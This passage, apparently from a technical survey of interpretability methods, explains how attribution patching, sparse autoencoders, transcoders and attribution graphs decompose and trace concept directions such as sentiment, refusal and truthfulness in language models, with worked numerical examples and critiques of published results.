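Integrated gradients did best on average, using the version that moves the whole input to save compute. Attribution patching was close behind on most tasks and sometimes ahead. Surprisingly, exact patching did much worse than either in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because compute limits forced them to use fewer prompts for it. Exact patching also tests each connection separately, so it doesn't show what happens when many change at once. With a fixed amount of compute, a rough estimate over many prompts may therefore be more useful than an exact measurement on a few.

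Newer methods have improved on these results. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the most effective strategies combined several rankings or filtered out components whose effects were unstable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) keeps the benchmark's two best attribution methods but swaps in RelP, which changes the rules for passing gradients back through the model, and reports that it works well for connections between large components.

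In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train the ranking directly. Each training step picks a random number k, mostly keeps the k highest-scoring components, and mixes values from the counterfactual prompt into the others. It then adjusts all the scores to preserve the model's original answer. Starting from equal scores, one step gives, on average, a weighted form of integrated gradients. Further training can correct for interactions between components.

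Matryoshka attribution leads the benchmark's public leaderboard on its other measure, average faithfulness, where higher is better. It scores 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The full model's faithfulness is 1 by definition, so an average of 5.6 means that the kept connections favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when the ranking leaves out components that oppose that answer. Such a ranking helps find what supports an answer, but an explanation of a concept score also has to include the components that lower it.

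Arora and colleagues note that this measure gives most of its weight to large circuits, so even a random ranking scores about 0.25. They therefore also measured how well small circuits preserve the model's choice between the two answers. By that measure, their method beat integrated gradients for some kinds of component and was close behind for others. The 5.6 therefore overstates the method's advantage for anyone who wants a short list of components.

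### From output tokens to a concept direction

All of these comparisons use logits or probabilities of output tokens. The formulas apply unchanged to a concept score s = d·x, because it also has a gradient. Palit and colleagues, for example, start their attributions from a difference-of-means direction scaled to length one.

The blog post *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (January 2025) measured refusal in Gemma-2-2b-it, the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, by projecting the layer 15 activation at the last token of the prompt template onto a refusal direction. It then computed the gradient of this score with respect to the residual stream at layer 5, took the dot product with each sparse feature's vector, and summed over the prompt tokens. A high total means that adding a little of the feature should raise the refusal score.

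They wrote three prompts close to the border between requests the model answers and requests it refuses. In the first they asked for a strategy for hugging a person, in the second how to run a lab experiment with a new bacterium, and in the third how to get a client to transfer a payment. The model answered all three. The features with the highest totals included one for sexual content on the first prompt, one for infectious disease on the second and one for scams on the third.

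To check these features, the researchers added them to the prompt tokens at layer 5, usually at each feature's highest recorded activation. The model then refused and gave reasons that matched the feature, such as the danger of working with a pathogen. On the hugging prompt, they also measured the refusal score, which rose much more with the top three features than with randomly chosen ones. This increase is better evidence about the direction than the wording of the refusals, since a model may refuse first and produce a reason afterwards.

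The experiment ranks features by gradient alone, so it shows which features can raise the score, not which ones produced it on these prompts. A feature can rank high even if it is inactive. An attribution would multiply the gradient by the change in the feature's activation, a_other − a, so a feature that is inactive in both runs would get zero.

The researchers also acknowledge that they chose layer 5 arbitrarily, wrote the three prompts by hand, and may have hidden differences between tokens by summing over them. They suspect the method would work less well on prompts the model already refuses, because the score may be saturated there. That would be the same problem as on the flat part of the S-curve.

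Two things suggest that errors will be smaller for concept scores than for output tokens. The score is linear in what the last writers add, whereas a log-probability applies another softmax. A score in a middle layer also has fewer layers between it and the patched component, and Zhang and Wang found that later layers cause most of the error. But none of the benchmarks above measures errors for concept scores, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution with any metric other than the next-token loss they tested. The large errors on factual prompts also suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the task.

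A new metric also needs its own check. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) confirms that its score tracks the behaviour under study before attributing that score to components. For a concept direction, one can also patch the components with the largest gradient estimates and a random sample of the others, using the concept score as the metric. In the 1,056-component model, patching 50 of each would take 100 runs, less than a tenth of a full sweep, and would show how far off the gradient estimates are for this direction.

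## How is a concept direction broken into sparse dictionary features?

Direct feature attribution and patching can show that MLP M wrote part of a sentiment score, but not what M was representing when it wrote. Sparse features help here because researchers can often tell what one stands for by reading the texts that activate it. A sparse autoencoder learns such features by reconstructing a model's activations from a few dictionary vectors at a time. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

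x = Σ_i f_i v_i + b + ε

Here f_i is the activation of feature i, which can't be negative, and v_i is its decoder vector. The vector b is constant, and ε is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the dictionary misses. A second vector for each feature, the encoder vector e_i, determines how active it is:

f_i = max(0, e_i·x + β_i)

where β_i is a constant called the encoder bias. Some encoders also apply a threshold, or keep only the most active features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes encoder weights as gates and decoder weights as the content that goes into the residual stream.

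Decomposing a concept direction d can mean comparing d with the decoder vectors, splitting its score on one prompt among the features, or running d through the encoder. These calculations can produce very different lists of features from the same dictionary.

### Comparing d with the decoder vectors

The simplest calculation is the dot product

alignment_i = d·v_i

which needs no prompt. If both vectors have length one, this is their cosine similarity. It shows how much the score would rise if feature i became more active by one unit.

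The table below gives invented values for the soup prompt and its negative twin, with d and the decoder vectors scaled to length one.

| Feature or term | d·v_i | Activation, positive prompt | Contribution | Activation, negative twin | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecstatic joy | 0.8 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Praise | 0.6 | 4 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.0 |
| An opinion follows | 0.2 | 25 | 5.0 | 25 | 5.0 |
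| Complaint | −0.5 | 0 | 0.0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Constant, d·b | | | 1.0 | | 1.0 |
| Error, d·ε | | | 1.6 | | 1.7 |
| **Concept score s** | | | **10.0** | | **7.2** |

The "ecstatic joy" feature ranks first by alignment, although it is inactive on both prompts. Some features are almost never active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that a dictionary can learn a decoder vector that points in the right direction while its encoder almost never selects that feature, because competing features are selected instead. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that two features can have identical decoder vectors and unrelated activations, or the reverse, even in a dictionary that reconstructs perfectly.

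Alignment is a quick way to find candidate features, but it can't show what produced a score. It can also miss features that matter only in combination. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that two features may each align poorly with a target but together push the stream into the region that activates it.

### Splitting the score on one prompt

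Taking the dot product of d with both sides of the reconstruction gives

s = Σ_i f_i (d·v_i) + d·b + d·ε

This is direct feature attribution with dictionary features in place of heads and MLP layers. The sum is exact only because ε is defined as the remainder. In the example, "an opinion follows" contributes the most to the positive prompt's score, even though its decoder vector is only weakly aligned with d. It contributes just as much to the negative twin's score, so it explains none of the 2.8 gap between the two. "Praise" accounts for 2.4 of the gap and the absence of "complaint" for 0.5, while the error reduces it by 0.1.

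Splitting a concept direction into features from a dictionary for the whole residual stream shows what the stream contains but not which component put it there. A separate dictionary for each component's output is more useful for tracing. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses dictionaries for the embedding, every attention layer and every MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. The stream is then a sum of features from known components, plus one error vector per dictionary and a term for the token's position.

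### Running d through the encoder

The encoder already turns vectors into features, so it seems natural to feed it d:

f_i(d) = max(0, e_i·d + β_i)

This often fails. Here is what the encoder might return for two features from the example and an unrelated one for numbered lists:

| Feature | e_i·d | β_i | Result for d | Result for d scaled to length 12 | Result for a vector of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
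| Praise | 0.5 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Complaint | −0.4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Numbered lists | 0.0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

According to the encoder, the sentiment direction consists of numbered lists. That result comes entirely from the bias, as the last column shows.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found this in practice. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Their vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, was the mean difference between activations for contrasting answers in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. The most active feature had an activation of 95.0 for this vector and 89.1 for a vector of zeros. The two most active features were also the top two for six other behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy.

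Part of the problem is that difference vectors are much shorter than the activations the encoder was trained on, so the bias outweighs the dot products. But making the vector longer doesn't solve the problem. Mayne and colleagues found that the model's activations have a large negative component along the top feature's direction whatever the prompt, and that the encoder's positive bias offsets it. Subtracting one set of activations from another removes this shared component but not the bias. In the table, "numbered lists" would likewise be off on real prompts if e_i·x were usually about −3.5, but making d longer never turns it off.

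An encoder also can't return negative coefficients. A positive-minus-negative direction should contain less "complaint" as well as more "praise", but the encoder gives "complaint" a coefficient of zero at either length. For each of seven behaviours, Mayne and colleagues looked at the 100 features whose activations differed most between the positive and negative prompts. Between 44 and 58 of them were more active on the negative ones, so the encoder would miss about half of the features that make up the direction.

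A missing negative coefficient can also activate the wrong feature. One feature in the corrigibility study was active on negative prompts but not on positive ones. Another was rarely active on either, but its cosine similarity with the first was −0.82. Because the vector pointed away from the first feature, it pointed towards the second, and the encoder marked the second as active.

The weight vector of a trained probe isn't an activation either, so there is no reason to expect the encoder to handle it better.

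### Expressing the direction without the encoder's errors

For a difference of means, Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the original activations and subtracting afterwards. Averaging the reconstruction over each set of prompts gives

d = Σ_i Δf_i v_i + Δε

where Δf_i is the difference in feature i's average activation, and Δε is the difference in average error. The constant b cancels. For the single soup pair, the difference is 4 times the "praise" vector minus 1 times the "complaint" vector, plus the change in error. The encoder sees only ordinary activations, and negative coefficients are allowed. The drawback is that errors enter from both sides of the subtraction. The formula also doesn't apply to a trained probe, because its weights aren't a difference of averages.

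Sparse regression works for any direction. It ignores the encoder and looks for a small set of coefficients θ_i that makes

‖d − Σ_i θ_i v_i‖²

as small as possible. Matching pursuit does this one feature at a time. It picks the decoder vector that best matches d, subtracts the matching part and repeats the search on the remainder. If the first pick has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with d, the remainder has length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the remainder is always perpendicular to the vector just picked. *Line of Sight* (2025) instead adjusts all the coefficients together, trading the cosine similarity of the reconstruction against the number of features it uses.

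The results have been mixed. Conmy and Nanda, in *Activation Steering with SAEs*, found one feature in GPT-2 XL that worked better than an existing steering vector for anger, but for weddings, the dictionary's reconstruction of the vector steered slightly worse than the original. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* applied a related algorithm, gradient pursuit, to a refusal vector in Phi-3 Mini and found several abstract features that together could steer the model.

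A reconstruction that is geometrically close to a vector may still lose the part that affects the model. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) studied task vectors, which carry the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as giving antonyms. Reconstructing them with the encoder noticeably weakened their effect in Gemma 1 2B. Optimising the encoder's coefficients produced vectors that worked about as well as the originals up to layer 14.

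Sparse regression is also ambiguous when two decoder vectors point in nearly opposite directions, because a negative amount of one is almost the same as a positive amount of the other. Mayne and colleagues point out that the right interpretation may depend on which feature is active when someone adds the vector. For tracing, we can resolve the ambiguity by checking activations on the prompt.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) avoids the mismatch by training a small dictionary on the steering vectors themselves, with no constant term in the decoder. The dictionary's features describe what those vectors have in common, so one would still have to find out when the model produces those features.

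### How much a few features recover

Different methods of ranking the features in a direction can give very different results. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained a probe on Qwen3-1.7B to distinguish questions the model would refuse to answer from those it would answer wrongly. Kazei ranked a dictionary's 32,768 features in three ways: by scaling the probe direction to the length of a typical activation and encoding it, by how closely each feature's decoder vector aligned with the direction, and by the difference in each feature's activation between refusals and wrong answers. Only one feature ranked in the top eight by all three methods. It promotes "As", the usual first word of the model's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff…").

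The cosine similarity between this feature and the probe direction was only 0.16, so the feature accounts for less than 3% of the direction's squared length. Yet projecting activations onto the feature's decoder vector separated refusals from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.895, close to the probe's 0.944. Two nearly perpendicular directions can both separate the same two groups if the groups differ along both. Adding the feature's vector at about half the length of a typical activation made all 30 tested wrong answers begin with a refusal opener, though only about 30% became actual refusals. The probe direction needed roughly twice the strength for a similar effect on the first word.

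A feature can capture much of what a probe detects even if its cosine similarity with the concept direction d is low. It can also have a large effect on behaviour without making up most of d.

Tiwari and colleagues directly measured how deleting features changed the score of their truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Deleting the 16 features best aligned with the probe changed the score by 16%. They then trained a weight between zero and one for each feature so that the weighted contributions matched the probe's score with as few features as possible. This method ranks features in a way that takes their activations into account, and deleting the top 16 changed the score by 40%. The two groups of 16 had only three features in common.

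The choice of features also affected the model's answers. Deleting the activation-aware set flipped 17.6% of the True/False answers, nearly three times as many as deleting the 16 best-aligned features. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1%. Deleting a feature removes its whole decoder vector, including the part perpendicular to d, so some of the flips from deleting features may have nothing to do with the probe's direction. The similar flip rates therefore don't show that 16 features recover nearly all of the direction's effect. The 40% change in the readout is a better measure of how much of the score these features account for.

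The dictionary's design also matters. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) changed the encoder of a dictionary for Qwen3-8B to score features by cosine similarity. Across eight classification datasets, the average score of the best single feature rose from 0.667 to about 0.81, and reconstruction remained just as good.

Larger dictionaries also tend to split features. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites earlier work showing that larger dictionaries learn both new features and finer versions of features in smaller dictionaries. In the soup example, "praise" might split into "praise for food", contributing 1.5, and "general praise", contributing 0.9. The total is still 2.4, but neither part looks as important as the original feature, and a film review might activate a different pair. Counting features is therefore a poor way to judge how concentrated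 a concept is. One should add up the contributions of closely related features before comparing prompts or dictionaries.

### When the error carries the signal

A dictionary's overall accuracy doesn't determine how well it captures d, which is just one direction among thousands. Tiwari and colleagues used a dictionary with a normalised squared error of 0.21, and Kazei used one that explained only half of the variance. Either dictionary could in principle reconstruct d perfectly or miss it altogether.

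The error can be highly structured. Engels and colleagues used a linear map to predict error vectors from the original activations, for dictionaries on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary. They infer that the dictionaries mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. A concept direction could lie partly in such a subspace, and the list of features would then miss that part even though a probe would find it.

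Checking d·ε on each prompt and in the difference between prompts shows how much the features leave unexplained. In the soup example, the error contributes 1.6 of the 10.0 score but hardly changes between the prompts, so the features explain the difference well. If the error contributed 0.9 on the positive prompt and −0.9 on the negative twin, it would be smaller on each prompt but account for 1.8 of the 2.8 gap. The claim that the "praise" feature produces the positive signal would then be mostly wrong, even if the feature's label were convincing.

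Marks and colleagues keep the error as a node in their circuits and estimate its effect in the same way as a feature's. They tested this on how Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B match verbs to singular or plural subjects. When they evaluated only the later two-thirds of each circuit, about 100 nodes explained most of Pythia's performance and about 500 explained most of Gemma's. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the models, while removing only those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

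Keeping an error node prevents its share of the score from being credited to named features, but doesn't explain what the error represents. The node is a whole vector, so it may hold many unrelated signals. Ge and colleagues call such errors uninterpretable leaf nodes, because the trace can't continue past them, and remove them before looking for a circuit. The resulting graph is cleaner but no longer accounts for the full score. When the error along d is large, attribution to whole heads and MLP layers is still exact and may be the most one can claim.

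### Why transcoders are better for tracing

To trace a feature back through an MLP layer, we need to know how earlier features affect it. An autoencoder reconstructs the layer's output but doesn't model how the layer computed it, so we still have to trace the feature through thousands of the layer's neurons, whose responses change with the prompt. A gradient gives the local effect of an earlier feature on a later one, but that effect may be strong for one prompt and absent for another.

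A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder but imitates the MLP itself, which makes the links between features much simpler. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, show that feature i in an earlier transcoder contributes

f_i × (v_i·e_j)

to the input of feature j in a later one at the same token. The dot product v_i·e_j depends only on the learned weights, and the activation f_i is the only part that varies with the prompt. If the dot product is 0.8, an activation of 5 contributes 4.0 and an activation of 2 contributes 1.6. The contribution of feature j to the concept score is then f_j (d·v_j), as before.

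As in the earlier traces, the normalisation scale has to stay fixed, and so do the attention weights if the link runs through a head. A strong positive link doesn't guarantee that the later feature will be active, because that feature writes nothing if its total input is below zero.

Because the dot products are fixed, we can also study a feature without choosing any prompts. Dunefsky and colleagues compared one feature's encoder vector in GPT-2 Small with the embeddings of all tokens. The best matches included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggested that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames. In a blind comparison in Pythia-410M, they could interpret 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features, so the transcoder features had simpler links without being less interpretable.

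Ge and colleagues used transcoders for the MLP layers in GPT-2 Small to trace a feature that is active inside square brackets. In text such as "[1 1 1 [2] 3]", an earlier feature for opening brackets supplied 104% of the traced feature's activation at "1" and 314% at "3". The shares exceed 100% because other features, mainly one for closing brackets, subtract from the total.

Transcoders also have errors, which are the differences between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's approximation. Even a transcoder that matches the output may compute it differently from the MLP, so interventions on the original model are still necessary.

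Ordinary autoencoder features have been hard to combine into explanations. Researchers who replicated the gradient-based method of Marks and colleagues in GPT-2 Small examined the feature with the largest effect on the next token for each of five prompts. This feature pointed to the right token in only two cases, a closing parenthesis after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". Even in those cases, the strongest features leading into it had no clear meaning or seemed irrelevant, such as one for casual exclamations. Five prompts in one small model are weak evidence, and the replication traced next tokens, not concept scores. The researchers suspected that the problem was fitting each dictionary to a single place in the network, and thought that transcoders whose features write to several layers would work better.

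## How is an attribution graph built backward from a probe direction?

Transcoders make the links between MLP features linear, so we can calculate how much each feature adds to a concept score, then how much earlier features add to each of those, and so on back to the prompt's tokens. An attribution graph collects the results for one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens, the active sparse features and the transcoders' errors, and each edge is the linear effect of one node on another. Ameisen and colleagues developed these graphs to explain why a model predicts a particular token. We can explain a concept score with the same procedure by starting from the score instead of the predicted token.

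### From the probe back to the tokens

Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate output vector for every MLP layer from there onward. Ordinary transcoders, with one per layer, also work. For the sentiment score at the last token of "I loved the soup. It was", the steps are:

1. Run the model on the prompt. Up to the probe's layer, store the attention weights, the normalisation scales and the MLP outputs.
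2. Replace each of these MLP layers with its transcoder, and list the features that are active at each token.
3. Add an error node for each layer and token to hold the transcoder's error, so the score stays exactly as it was.
4. Freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at their stored values.
5. Start a backward pass from d at the probe's layer and token. A graph for a next token would start from that token's unembedding vector at the end of the network.
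6. Use the result to calculate every earlier node's edge to the score.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 for each active feature, starting from its encoder vector instead of d.

The error nodes matter because small inaccuracies build up from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model without correcting the errors, the modified model predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. An error node has no incoming edges, so the trace stops there.

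The edge from feature i to the concept score is

edge(i → s) = f_i × Σ_ℓ d·(J_ℓ v_iℓ)

Here f_i is the feature's activation and v_iℓ is its output vector for layer ℓ. The matrix J_ℓ describes how a vector added at that layer and token reaches the probe. J_ℓ is a sum over all routes through attention heads and residual connections, with everything frozen. The sum over ℓ stops at the probe's layer. For an edge to another feature j, the encoder vector e_j replaces d, and the sum over ℓ stops where j reads the residual stream.

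Here are invented edges for the soup prompt. The "positive verdict" feature is active at the final "was", and the "words for liking" feature is active at "loved".

| Source | Edge to the score | Edge to "positive verdict" |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive verdict" | 3.0 | |
| "Words for liking" | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Token embeddings | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| MLP error | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| **Total** | **10.0** | **5.0** |

The edges to the score add up to s, though in a real graph the sum must also include the constant bias terms. Likewise, the edges to a feature add up to its input before the threshold.

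Because attention is frozen, the graph doesn't show why a head attended to "loved". Some newer graphs add nodes for attention, and the website Neuronpedia now offers them for one small model, according to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026).

### Adding up influence and pruning

The "words for liking" feature has a direct edge of 3.0 to the score, but it also drives "positive verdict". To measure its influence over all paths, we take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges into each node by their total. The feature then supplies 30% of the score directly and 80% of the input to "positive verdict", which supplies another 30% of the score. Its influence is

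0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.54

For a whole graph, let A be the matrix of these normalised edges. Paths with one step are in A, paths with two steps are in A², and so on. Their sum is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends because edges only run forward through the model.

If "words for liking" gets all its input from the token "loved", the token embeddings have a total influence of 0.90 and the error has the other 0.10. Ameisen and colleagues call the embeddings' share the replacement score. On one of their prompts, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. Nearly two-thirds of the influence in the per-layer graph therefore came from errors that nobody could trace further.

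Influence has no sign, so a feature that lowers the score by 3.0 counts as much as one that raises it by 3.0, and we have to look at the edges to tell them apart. Influence is still a reasonable guide to what happens in the real model. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another and the effect that ablating the first had on the second. They kept attention fixed in their interventions, so this result doesn't cover effects that run through attention weights.

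A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning keeps the most influential nodes until they hold a chosen share of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by its normalised weight multiplied by the influence of the node it leads to, and removes the weakest edges in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues give these results for one prompt:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
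|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from nodes still in the graph. Lowering the pruning threshold from 95% to 80% makes the graph much easier to read but cuts completeness by about a fifth. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose their thresholds by hand. A feature's absence from a pruned graph therefore doesn't show that the feature had no effect.

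### What circuit-tracer accepts and what it costs

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that builds these graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. Originally, users could start a graph from one or more logits or from a function of them, such as the difference between two. The documentation now also lists directions as custom targets and includes a demonstration notebook. If the probe comes from a middle layer, the backward pass has to start at that layer, because a direction found at layer 14, for example, may represent something else in the final stream, where the model computes its logits.

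By default, *circuit-tracer* keeps 80% of the node influence and 98% of the edge influence, and it limits a graph to 7,500 feature nodes. Finding the edges into each feature takes a separate backward pass, so a graph at that limit needs 7,500 of them. Full backward passes would take about as much compute as 15,000 forward passes, or about 14 times as much as patching each component in the earlier 1,056-component model. The actual amount is lower because these backward passes skip the MLPs and can stop at the probe's layer instead of covering the whole network.

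Longer prompts have more active features. At about 100 active features per token, a 75-token prompt reaches the limit. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues suggest always expanding the most influential features found so far, so that the graph omits the less important ones.

This method also requires trained transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with two million features for Gemma-2-2B takes about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. Researchers can then reuse it for any prompt and any direction.

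### Concept-Targeted Attribution

Palit and colleagues used circuit-tracer to build graphs from probe directions and called the method Concept-Targeted Attribution. They studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, using published cross-layer transcoders for both. Their four concepts were:

- **Toxicity:** toxic sentences and detoxified versions of the same sentences.
- **Sentiment:** positive and negative film reviews.
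- **Reasoning:** questions that require combining several facts and questions that require only one.
- **Truthfulness:** true and false statements, including ones about cities and translations.

The probe direction for each concept and layer was the difference between the class means at the last token. Each class had 5,000 examples, and a fifth of the examples were held out to measure the probe's accuracy.

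The researchers chose the layer where the probe's average score on positive examples rises most in a single step, requiring its accuracy there to be close to the best. They call this layer the belief point. Accuracy alone wouldn't identify it, because a probe can stay accurate long after the model has formed the concept.

In many models, the residual stream vector gets longer with depth, as Ameisen and colleagues point out. A longer vector can have a higher score without pointing more closely along d. The direction also differs from layer to layer. A steep rise may therefore partly reflect a change of scale, which is a weakness of this rule. Dividing each score by the vector's length would help separate a change of scale from closer alignment with d.

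For 50 prompts per concept, Palit and colleagues built a probe graph from the concept score and a token graph from the next token's logit. They then removed the features that appeared only in the probe graph, only in the token graph, or in both. The table shows the average score after each removal and, in brackets, the share of prompts whose predicted token changed.

| Concept and probe layer | Probe accuracy | Original score | Probe-only features removed | Token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
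|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-2-2B** | | | | | |
| Toxicity, 22 | 90.0% | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment, 21 | 80.1% | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning, 15 | 87.6% | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness, 14 | 88.2% | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | | | | | |
| Toxicity, 14 | 90.9% | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
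| Sentiment, 15 | 63.0% | −0.47 | 2.40 (0%) | −0.48 (100%) | 0.45 (25%) |
| Reasoning, 9 | 76.5% | 0.60 | 0.39 (0%) | 0.57 (100%) | −0.33 (58%) |
| Truthfulness, 1 | 55.2% | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

As with toxicity, removing the probe-only features for sentiment in Gemma lowered the score sharply but never changed the predicted token. These two results are the best evidence that starting from d can find features that a next-token graph misses.

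### How separate are the two groups of features?

In Gemma, removing the shared features changed the concept score more than removing the probe-only features for every concept except sentiment. For truthfulness, removing the shared features lowered the score by 38.9, while removing the probe-only features lowered it by 12.0. These results, in the last column of the table, don't support a claim as strong as Palit and colleagues' conclusion that a model uses causally non-overlapping circuits to represent a concept and to generate text. Some features matter only to the concept score, but much of that score depends on features that also help produce the next token.

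Another problem is that a feature above the probe's layer can't change the concept score, whatever it represents. If most token-only features were that late, removing them would leave the score unchanged even if the two computations overlapped heavily in earlier layers. A cross-layer feature that starts below the probe can also influence the token mainly through its output vectors for layers above the probe.

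Palit and colleagues don't report which layers the token-only features came from. Judging by the sizes of the graphs, some probably came from layers after the probe's, although the paper says both graphs were extracted at the probe's layer. For truthfulness in Llama, where the probe is at layer 1, the probe graph had about 23 features and the token graph about 371. Removing the token-only features changed the score slightly, so at least some of them must come early enough to affect it.

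Sentiment in Llama is a useful check because its probe is at layer 15, the model's last layer, so few if any features can come after it. Removing about 289 token-only features still changed the score by only 0.01. That suggests some real separation, although the probe's 63% accuracy makes it a poor measure of sentiment.

The groups also differ in size, with about 190 probe-only features and 347 token-only features for toxicity in Gemma. Palit and colleagues didn't remove equally large random groups of active features for comparison. A fairer test would use only features up to the probe's layer and remove the same number from each group, along with a random group of that size.

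Several of the Llama results are weak. The truthfulness probe is barely better than guessing. Removing its 11 or so probe-only features changed the score by 0.001, while removing the token-only features changed it by 0.02, which is the reverse of the expected pattern. For sentiment, removing the probe-only features moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40. That is about five times as far from zero, with the opposite sign, although Palit and colleagues say the removal reduced the size of the score.

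In the Gemma reasoning experiment, all the test prompts scored negative, so removing the probe-only features raised the score towards zero. The result is therefore evidence about the features that made the prompts look unlike reasoning, not about those that write a positive reasoning signal.

### What the features and the graph's shape can tell us

For toxicity, most of the information came from two features in the first layer. Palit and colleagues describe one as responding to insults about mental capacity and the other to expletives and slurs. Each appeared in about half the prompts. When either was present, a simple regression predicted a score more than 17 points higher. The toxicity probe therefore seems to depend heavily on particular words in this dataset.

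For sentiment, the most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 graphs and was almost equally active on positive and negative reviews. Palit and colleagues think it marks the style of a film review, but in the toxicity study they described the same feature as responding to expletives and slurs. A feature that responded only to expletives and slurs would be unlikely to appear in that many film reviews, so at least one of these descriptions is too narrow, and a plausible label isn't enough to identify what a feature writes.

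The regression also used only whether a feature was present, not how active it was. By the probe's layer, it explained just 8% of the variation in sentiment scores. Positive and negative reviews may contain many of the same features in different amounts, and word order and negation matter too.

Palit and colleagues then used the shape of the graphs to predict how accurate the probe was at each layer. They calculated 35 measures for each graph, such as its density, its largest edge weight and how concentrated its influence was. They averaged each measure over 100 prompts for each concept and layer, then trained a model made of many small decision trees on the averages.

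In Gemma, predicted and actual accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.91, and the predictions explained 84% of the variance. Using the average accuracy at each layer as the prediction gave a correlation of 0.08. More accurate layers tended to have graphs in which a few strong paths carried much of the influence.

This result is less surprising than it looks because the test left out individual layers, so the training data usually included neighbouring layers for the same concept. On one example prompt per concept, graphs from adjacent layers had an overlap of about 0.9 from the early middle layers onward, where overlap is the number of features in both graphs divided by the number in at least one of them. The model could therefore do well by interpolating between neighbouring layers.

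Leaving out a whole concept is a harder test. In Gemma, the correlation was still between 0.93 and 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning. In Llama, it ranged from −0.74 to 0.48 across concepts. The pattern may be real in Gemma, but it doesn't yet give a reliable way to judge a probe in another model, and it doesn't show which features write the direction.

The experiments took about 37 hours on a single 80-gigabyte GPU and produced roughly 10,400 graphs for Gemma, or at most 13 seconds per graph. Once the transcoders exist, researchers can therefore check many prompts instead of relying on one.

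### One prompt or the difference between two

A graph for one prompt includes features that contribute just as much to its negative twin. To learn why the soup prompt scores higher than the twin, we need a graph of the difference.

One way is to build both graphs and subtract matching edges. Suppose a feature has activation f and a link of strength w to the score on the positive prompt, and f′ and w′ on the twin. The difference between its edges is

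f·w − f′·w′ = (f − f′)(w + w′)/2 + (w − w′)(f + f′)/2

The first part comes from the change in the feature's activation, and the second from the change in its link. Suppose a food feature at "soup" has an activation of 5 on both prompts, but a head attends to "soup" more on the positive prompt. If the link is 0.4 on the positive prompt and 0.1 on its twin, the feature contributes 2.0 and 0.5, and the whole difference of 1.5 comes from the link. Tracing the food feature further back won't explain this difference, because the attention weights caused it.

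Finding features that matter because they are off also requires two graphs. In the earlier soup example, the absence of the "complaint" feature accounted for 0.5 of the gap between the two scores. A graph of the positive prompt alone has no node for it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compare related prompts and look at features that are active on at least one of them. Adding such a feature to the graph where it is inactive can show which earlier features suppressed it.

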